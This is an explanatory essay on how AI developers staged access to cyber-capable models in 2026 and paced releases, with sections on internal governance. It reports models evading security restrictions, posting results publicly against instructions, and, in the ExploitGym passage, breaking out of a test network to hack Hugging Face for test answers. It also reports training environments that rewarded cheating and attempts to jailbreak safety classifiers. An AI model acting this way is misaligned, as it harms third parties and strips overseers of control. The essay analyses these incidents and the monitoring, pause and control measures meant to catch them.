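On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. It offered the model only to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

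On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, since one repair to widely used software protects many people who will never have access to the model.

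### One model with two sets of safeguards

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it released Fable 5 to everyone and judged the new safeguards robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. But Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and the ones it launched with Fable 5 were deliberately imprecise. For example, most requests about biology or chemistry went to the weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, whether or not they were dangerous.

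Anthropic reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions and that users were told when this happened. In the other sessions, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. The rate varies widely between users, since a virologist might trigger the safeguards many times a day and a novelist might never trigger them.

An outsider needed access to a partner's account to use Mythos Preview, but once the models were paired, anyone could open an account for Fable 5 and try to get past the classifiers to the abilities that Mythos 5 users had. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such technique, and aims to make them slow and expensive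 enough that it can catch attackers before they do much. To help catch them, it started keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos both went offline temporarily in June after a US government order. By November, when Anthropic released version 5.2 of each, organisations no longer needed an invitation to Glasswing to use Mythos. They could apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or one for the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

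The cybersecurity programme also covers advanced abilities in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic sells for everyday work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 81.3% on a test called CVE Rediscovery, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. These results suggest why the programme extends beyond Mythos. When an ordinary model is that capable, restricting only Mythos achieves little, and Anthropic has to decide who may use each model without its safeguards.

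### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI launched its own cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's, though still carefully gated. In August, OpenAI divided it into two tiers. By November they worked like this:

| Access | Who can get it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
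| Standard | Any eligible customer | General-purpose models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | Fewer refusals on several models, but not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations that pass stronger checks | Fewer refusals on more models, including Astra, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

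An individual who applies for Blue must be an adult with a paid account, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI may still refuse them after considering the risk, the intended use and how much they could do for cybersecurity in general. Daybreak is off by default, so approved users must switch it on. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not build the access into a product for their own customers.

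Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattacks, was first released to a much smaller group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that in September OpenAI gave its full cyber abilities to a handful of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI would not name the organisations. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra could help defenders with less potential for misuse, but Blue users still did not have access in November.

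### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon

Google opened its Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026 with a smaller model built for cybersecurity. The program already had more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose technology millions of others rely on. The rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* require a background check on each organisation's security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use it and may not resell it.

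Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, reported that Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September to Fairwind members and no other outsiders. Thousands of Google's own employees were already using it. Members and Google's internal teams got a version without guardrails against cyberattacks. It is unclear how many of the 650 organisations used it. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, added that Google was still adjusting the public version's guardrails using feedback from early testers, and was taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to models.

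The limited stage ended after 13 days, on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Paying Pro and Ultra subscribers got the model in the Gemini app, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). Thirteen days is very little time to repair software, but it may be enough to find obvious faults in a guardrail. Google had also reserved the version without guardrails for defenders, giving them an advantage that could outlast the limited stage.

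### Telling defenders from attackers

Flynn calls early access an "adaptation window" in which defenders strengthen their systems before attackers can use the new abilities. This helps only if the developer can tell defenders from attackers, defenders can fix the weaknesses they find in time, access doesn't spread beyond them, and attackers don't already have comparable abilities.

It is easy to recognise Cisco or the Linux Foundation as a defender, but vetting gets harder as a programme grows, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Suppose that 0.5% of applicants have bad intentions, and that vetting rejects 95% of them but also 10% of honest applicants. With 200 applicants, the developer would admit an expected 0.05 attackers. With 100,000, it would admit an expected 25 and turn away 9,950 honest applicants.

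An identity check also can't establish what someone will do next. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, uses the same techniques as a criminal and differs mainly in having the owner's permission. OpenAI and Google therefore limit what members may do as well as who can join. Such rules work best when the developer can see what members do, but some customers want privacy, so the companies have had to compromise. Anthropic, for example, is preparing a system that runs its automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

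### Finding flaws and fixing them

The evidence that these models find flaws is strong. By 2 June, the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Google reports that Argon found a critical flaw that earlier leading models had missed in software used by hospitals worldwide.

There is much less evidence about repairs. Anthropic gave no total for flaws fixed, and wrote that checking, reporting and patching them was now the bottleneck. Zorz notes that Google did not say whether anyone had fixed the hospital flaw. When OpenAI described two previously unknown flaws that Astra had used in a test, two days before releasing the model, it was still reporting them to the software's maintainers.

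The first partners found an average of roughly 200 serious flaws each in eight weeks. A partner that could fix 15 a week would have repaired 120 by then, leaving 80. It would be safer than before, but anyone who stole its list of remaining flaws could use them to break into its software. Repairs take even longer when thousands of customers must each install the new version. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

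AI can speed up repairs too. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before releasing it. Google says its tools can produce a verified patch in minutes instead of weeks. If so, most of the remaining time will go to reviewing and installing patches, and a better model won't necessarily shorten those steps. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting the repaired software into use.

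### Keeping access from spreading

Each new member gives outsiders another possible way in, through a stolen password, a careless contractor or a dishonest employee. If every organisation had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations, 87% with 200 and more than 99% with 650. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a developer should plan for leaks instead of assuming that vetting will prevent them.

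There is little public evidence about actual leaks. Feedbagel, the news aggregator that published *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, carries a headline about unauthorised users reaching Mythos, but the headline doesn't establish how they got in or whether they did any harm. A leaked login would be far less serious than leaked weights, because Anthropic could close the account.

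To help more organisations without giving each one access, OpenAI signed up 16 security and consulting firms in August, including IBM, Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, to use its cyber models on their customers' behalf. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the firms give customers the results but not access to the models. This leaves fewer accounts to protect, but each is a more attractive target because a security firm knows the weaknesses of many customers.

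### How long the head start lasts

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. At least one rival, OpenAI, was faster. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But a rival's hosted model helps attackers only if they can get past its safeguards, so the release of comparable open-weight models matters more.

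In August, the UK institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, attackers would have had a comparable open model between early August and early November 2026. The first Glasswing partners would have had four to seven months to prepare, and the 150 organisations invited in June only two to five. The estimate is rough because a model may match another model's test scores before it matches that model's best work on real systems.

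Even a short head start can do lasting good, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. The benefit is greatest if defenders find the flaws that attackers would have found later, which is more likely when defenders have the same model that others will eventually use. However, the benefit doesn't automatically extend to code written next year or to flaws that only a stronger model can find, so defenders will need early access again each time models improve substantially.

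### Why weak testing makes staging more important

In *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, gives a different reason for limiting access. Stein-Perlman argues that staging matters more when a developer is bad at finding dangerous abilities in tests, building safeguards that withstand attack, and catching misuse. A developer that reliably did all three would seem not to need staging, but at the time of writing Stein-Perlman thought no company did them all very well. The post tentatively recommends withholding fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model carry out long tasks) at first, or giving fuller access only to trusted users or to a group small enough to monitor closely.

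Anthropic's decisions in 2026 partly fit this argument. It restricted Mythos Preview while it lacked adequate safeguards, and released Fable 5 once it thought it had them. But good safeguards on one company's model don't protect anyone from a careless competitor's model six months later. Defenders would still benefit from a head start, so staging can be worthwhile even for a developer that does everything else well.

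The argument also reveals a weakness in some defenders-first releases. A developer with poor safeguards needs a limited stage to find out where they fail, but trusted users who get a version without safeguards can't test them. Google's 13 days helped with this only to the extent that early testers used the guardrails intended for the public. A developer that wants to help defenders early and also test its safeguards could give defenders the unrestricted version and pay a separate group to attack the public one, as Anthropic did before launching Fable 5.

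### Who gets chosen and who gets blocked

Critics can object that private companies are deciding who deserves protection first. When OpenAI doesn't name its alpha testers, outsiders can't check whether it chose the organisations that most needed Astra or its best customers. Forlini reports that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, which makes it reasonable to suspect that it favours its best customers. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, and all three companies now publish at least some criteria. They would answer the objection better by publishing how many applicants they accept and reject, by sector and country. If a government made the choice instead, the decision would be more accountable to voters in that country but not to anyone elsewhere, as became clear in 2026 when US officials approved which customers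 could use certain models.

Early access also favours large American firms. All 11 of Glasswing's outside launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and Fairwind applicants go through a Google Cloud account team. A small bank that competes with JPMorganChase could reasonably complain that its rival secured its systems first. Anthropic's expansion to more than 15 countries helps somewhat, as do its donations to open-source groups and the $1 billion in credits for defenders advertised in OpenAI's *Daybreak*. The best reply is that small organisations also depend on large suppliers' software, so a repair to Microsoft's or Apple's products protects the small bank too, although it doesn't fix flaws in the bank's own systems.

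Limits on access stop some honest people from doing their jobs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this about Astra but argued that, without adequate safeguards, the same abilities would make attackers more effective. Fable 5's approach is less restrictive than a refusal because the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. Vetted specialists can also apply to have the relevant safeguards lifted.

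Applying for access takes time, though, which a defender doesn't have during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused. Hugging Face said this forced it to use an open Chinese model instead. Organisations that expect to need emergency help can apply in advance, but many won't think of it until they are under attack, so developers also need a way to approve them within hours.

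## Release speed and learning from use

Early access gives defenders a head start that lasts only until somebody releases a comparable model, so its value depends on how fast developers move. Software companies usually prefer rapid iteration, in which a team releases a small change, measures the results, corrects its mistakes and starts again, often within days. OpenAI applies a similar idea, which it calls iterative deployment, to whole generations of models. The developer releases a series of moderately better models, and both it and society learn from each one before the next arrives.

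### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* traces its approach of learning from use to a change in how the company expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive. OpenAI used to expect AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, a developer could prepare only by treating existing systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The contrast seems overstated, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes and studied each before publishing the next.

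The argument for iterative deployment has four premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss things that real use reveals.
2. A small step in ability can do only a small amount of harm.
3. Users and institutions adapt to each model before the next one arrives.
4. The developer corrects the faults it finds before it takes the next step.

OpenAI allows for exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits, the company might offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed and keep the model private.

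### What laboratory tests miss

Using a model can reveal problems that tests miss. In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when a security restriction blocked them, but this one kept looking for a way round it. It also sometimes broke the rules through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's existing tests had caught neither problem, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

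OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

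Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. Before letting the model work widely as an agent inside the company, Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

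In both cases, though, the users were the company's own staff, and the company was watching. This supports trying a model on a few people before many. It is much weaker evidence that a developer needs to release a model to the public to find its faults, although only public use will show what millions of strangers do with it.

### How large the steps are

A series of releases is gradual only if each model is slightly better than the last, and developers can't fully control how much a model improves. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as worth several ordinary release cycles.

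How much a new model improves on the last one also depends on the measure. The report disclosed an unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of abilities, which Zvi estimated to be about a month of normal progress. But on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

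A small improvement in ability can greatly increase the harm a model can do. Suppose an attack has ten stages and fails if any stage fails. A model that succeeds at each stage 90% of the time completes the attack about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the next model succeeds at each stage 95% of the time, it completes the attack about 60% of the time. A developer that tested only single stages would see only the modest improvement from 90% to 95%.

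### How soon the next model comes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or a new top model about every three months. Mythos Preview followed in April and Fable 5 in June, which shortened the interval to about two months. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi reviewed the 319-page safety report for the June models, having already read similar reports for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

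OpenAI's main version number changed more slowly, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. But the company released several updates in between, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A programmer may be able to learn how a new model behaves in two or three months, but a school that reviews its assessment rules every summer adapts much more slowly. If the school wrote its 2025 rules with Opus 4 in mind, Anthropic would have released at least four stronger models before the next review. The school might not need new rules for each model, since a ban on AI-written essays applies however well the model writes. It would need new rules if a model could do something new, such as complete a whole term's project, and it might not find out until students were already using it.

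OpenAI accepts that the third premise could fail. In its policy recommendations, it considers a future in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, develops and spreads at unprecedented speed. It says society may find it difficult to adapt in the "normal way", and that typical regulation may not help much.

### Whether developers fix faults in time

Rapid iteration works well when a fault is obvious and the developer can reverse it. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update within days because it made the model too flattering. Less visible faults take longer to find, but developers have been giving themselves less time to find them. Also in April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Mythos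 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the UK's AI Security Institute had no chance to test before release. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra shortly before its public release.

Testing more often isn't necessarily better. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic extended this to six months because its teams were spending their time running tests instead of developing better ones.

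Better tests also soon become too easy for new models. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top scores on most of its tests of autonomous work. In a review of that month's risk report, METR observes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements.

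Some faults persist through several model releases. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats by its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger. But Anthropic released three new flagship models, Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, before fixing the fault.

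Anthropic did better when it paused to fix problems before continuing. It trains models partly by trial and error in simulated tasks, called environments, and by spring 2026 it was producing these faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, which can teach a model to cheat elsewhere. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and put those back only after fixing them. The repair was incomplete because reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms.

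OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. On 20 July, it published its account of the long-running model as an example of iterative deployment working. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) later disclosed that, on the same day, the company shut down a service it used for training because its agents had broken into the company's research infrastructure. Fixing the known faults in one model had not protected OpenAI from undiscovered ones.

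### How a release can bring the next one closer

Critics of iterative deployment object more fundamentally that releases can speed up development. A successful release brings in revenue and investment that pay for a larger model, and it pushes competitors to respond by showing them what is possible. A developer can therefore learn a great deal from a release and still be less prepared for the next model, because it arrives sooner. OpenAI similarly concedes that people in the field disagreed about ChatGPT's release, which those who expected gradual progress saw as a chance to learn and those who expected a leap saw as a setback for safety.

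Suppose that without a release, the next model would arrive in 12 months and its safety work would also take 12 months. Releasing the current model teaches the developer enough to finish that work in 9 months, but it also brings in money and competition that speed up the next model. The safety work would be finished a month before the next model if that model arrived in 10 months, but a month after it if the model arrived in 8. Nobody has measured whether releases speed up safety work more than they speed up the next model. This would be hard to measure because no one can observe what would have happened if ChatGPT had not been released.

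Commercial pressure gives a company like OpenAI strong reasons to release its next model as soon as it can. OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Investors were disappointed because Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026).

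Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove the problem, because its developer can still use it to build the next one. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, though the company had no plans to release it. By mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. If developers kept such models to themselves, research could speed up just as much, while outsiders would be less able to anticipate what was coming. The objection therefore applies more to racing to build more capable models than to letting the public use them.

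Developers have also written competition into their safety policies. When OpenAI added its clause about careless competitors in April 2025, it said it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected. The clause weakens the fourth premise, since a developer could release its next model before its safeguards met its own standard. The requirement to announce any such change at least lets outsiders see when a company uses the exception.

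In its policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. It doesn't promise to delay a release in the meantime.

### Two speeds for two kinds of decision

A company can make different decisions at different speeds. In his letter to shareholders for 2015, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, compared decisions that are nearly impossible to reverse to one-way doors, and said companies should make them slowly and after consultation. He said most decisions are two-way doors, meaning they can be reversed, so a small group can make them quickly. Bezos worried that large companies use the slow process for too many decisions. He added that companies that use the fast process for irreversible decisions tend to fail before they become large.

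An AI developer can usually reverse a change that shortens a chatbot's replies, but it can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. Much of the work falls between these extremes, and companies assess it case by case. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped using its leading models in research clusters for any work that let the models run code or reach the internet. It then decided whether each kind of work could safely resume, and moved safety research to the new secure environments first. Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products continued while the largest training run was on hold.

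The practice of releasing reversible changes quickly and others slowly fails when a team misclassifies a change, most often because it asks only whether it can undo the change to the software. Suppose a chatbot gets a button that publishes a conversation as a web page. Engineers can remove the button in a minute, so the team treats the change as reversible. But by the time they remove it, search engines and strangers may have copied thousands of pages, some with medical details that users thought only a friend would see.

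Users of OpenAI's long-running model had told it to post its results only in an internal chat channel, but it followed other instructions and posted them to a public contest for training a small language model efficiently. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The disclosure was harmless. If the post had contained a customer's secrets, closing it would have been just as easy, but too late to keep them private.

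A feature can also change category after a team has classified it, as an email assistant does when it starts sending messages without the user's approval. And the team that classifies a feature often wants to release it soon, so it is tempted to choose the quick process. If a company makes 1,000 changes a year, 2% of them are hard to undo, and its teams miss one in ten of those, two hard-to-undo changes will go through the quick process every year. Having someone outside the team check a sample of the quick changes would catch some of these, with little delay to the 980 that are easy to undo.

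### The disagreement of August 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to reach opposite conclusions about how fast to develop AI. On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report that cited recent security incidents and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developer's or users' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". But the company was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI explained why it had paused some of its training.

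OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident, early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks, and rapid progress in its own research. It argued that a more capable model is riskier to train and test, even if nobody outside the company can use it. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It needed time to extend that monitoring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum".

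Anthropic replied that it already had the safeguards OpenAI was pausing to build. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said these safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, so it didn't need one as long as it followed them. It had some grounds for saying this. Besides freezing its training environments in April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had stopped most work on new features until each team met strict conditions for returning.

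Anthropic had also long argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones set the pace. The version of its policy that took effect on 8 July says this situation "has not yet arisen". Six weeks later, OpenAI had slowed down and Anthropic was among the companies carrying on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reported that Meta was also carrying on, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real danger was a few companies controlling AI.

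On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused, for several weeks, the riskier training environments for its unreleased models. It had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models after learning that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during testing. Its earlier safety work had largely overlooked such tests, and it had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts. Anthropic had therefore been overconfident in its safeguards in at least one important area.

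OpenAI slowed work on its Astra-class models much more than its work overall. In the week after it tightened the rules for Astra, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that controlling the pace of AI also requires considering where the freed computing power goes. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause in training would delay later ones instead.

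By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower growth in models' abilities, and Altman had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", according to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Altman also told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that he expected progress on safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. Anthropic distinguishes between slowing down alone and slowing down together with its competitors, and in June it had already called on the major laboratories to slow or pause, so Amodei's position was not a complete reversal. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June call came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public.

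More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Verification matters because a company could blame safety for a delay that had other causes. Some readers of OpenAI's announcement suspected that laboratories would use safety pauses to explain disappointing training runs, and 刘 points out that outsiders would find it hard to tell a pause made for safety from one used as an excuse.

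## Who decides inside the company

Outsiders can rarely check why a company paused or released a product, so the way the company decides matters a good deal. Suppose a product team has promised customers a new model in October. Its members have worked on the model for months, some will earn a bonus from the launch, and they ran many of the safety tests themselves. If they also decide whether the test results are good enough, they will probably say yes, even if everyone is honest. Developers therefore ask other people to judge the evidence, and they give someone outside the team the authority to refuse the release.

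### From the written case to the board

At OpenAI the process starts with a Capabilities Report, which gives a model's test results. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable weaknesses in the evidence. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. For example, if staff accepted a weak filter because only 50 vetted firms used the model, they would have to reconsider before 5,000 firms used it.

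OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads these reports. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for a year at a time, and its chair, who settles disagreements within the group. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group can't block a release by delaying its advice.

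The board ranks above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. This power is effective for a hosted model, which the board could order the company to switch off, but it would have little effect on open weights unless the board acted before release.

OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, though the company may withhold highly sensitive details. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework, which the company promises to investigate. An engineer who thinks a test was badly run can therefore object, but the complaint goes to the same company that wants to release the model.

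Good reviewers also need good reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that produces them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge whether a Risk Report is adequate. If both must agree, the officer has a veto, though using it against the person who runs the company takes some courage. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose most of its directors, provides a check from outside management. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and, like the board, can refuse a release that Anthropic justifies largely by comparison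 with competitors.

Google DeepMind relies on internal committees. The February 2025 version of its framework named several, including an AGI Safety Council, to review the company's plans for models that approach a dangerous level. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so Google's management can overrule it, and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, can overrule Google's management. None of these bodies is independent in the way that Anthropic's Trust is meant to be.

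Adding reviewers helps less if they all read the same evidence. Suppose an advisory group, a chief executive and a board would each overlook a dangerous fault 30% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook it only 2.7% of the time. But if the tests fail to reveal the fault in a fifth of cases, all three will overlook it at least 20% of the time.

### Internal use as the first stage

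A company's staff usually use a model well before customers do, sometimes with fewer safeguards and with the model able to access the company's code and computers. Release reviews can miss this stage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers an agent used only internally if it is a substantial advance in capability, while its Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use only in some cases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but found the proposed safeguards against them inadequate.

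METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, treats internal use more like a staged rollout. The developer runs quick tests before giving new teams access to a model, giving the model new tools, or letting it run significant internal operations. It also tests after every doubling of effective computing power during training.

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered how much damage a model could do before release. It was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a test called ExploitGym. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The models had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal service.

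According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through the research network to a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the test's answers, broke into its production systems and took the answers from a database. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that they were fixated on solving the test.

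OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, but by the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and was containing it.

Controls that begin at release would not have covered this incident, because OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype. Measuring a model's most dangerous abilities also means removing safeguards that customers would have to get past, so the test can be riskier than the product. During the test, OpenAI depended almost entirely on the barriers around the models.

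After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It also halted its riskiest research and later paused some training. The company regularly briefed the Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's understanding of the attack, while METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began assessing the models' behaviour. However, Fortune reports that OpenAI described its August safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

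OpenAI rebuilt parts of its research network so that a single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rule requires staff to pause flagged activity unless they can clear it within 30 minutes. It matters most when nobody is sure what is happening. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. might otherwise hesitate to interrupt an expensive training run, but under the rule, an engineer who is still unsure must stop the run and doesn't have to persuade an executive first.

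Software can do a lot in half an hour, and OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes between detecting worrying activity and issuing an alert, so an hour could pass before anyone stopped the model. In November the company described faster controls. Models now train in environments cut off from the internet, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that one has got online. Research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A person still has to give that instruction when an alert is ambiguous.

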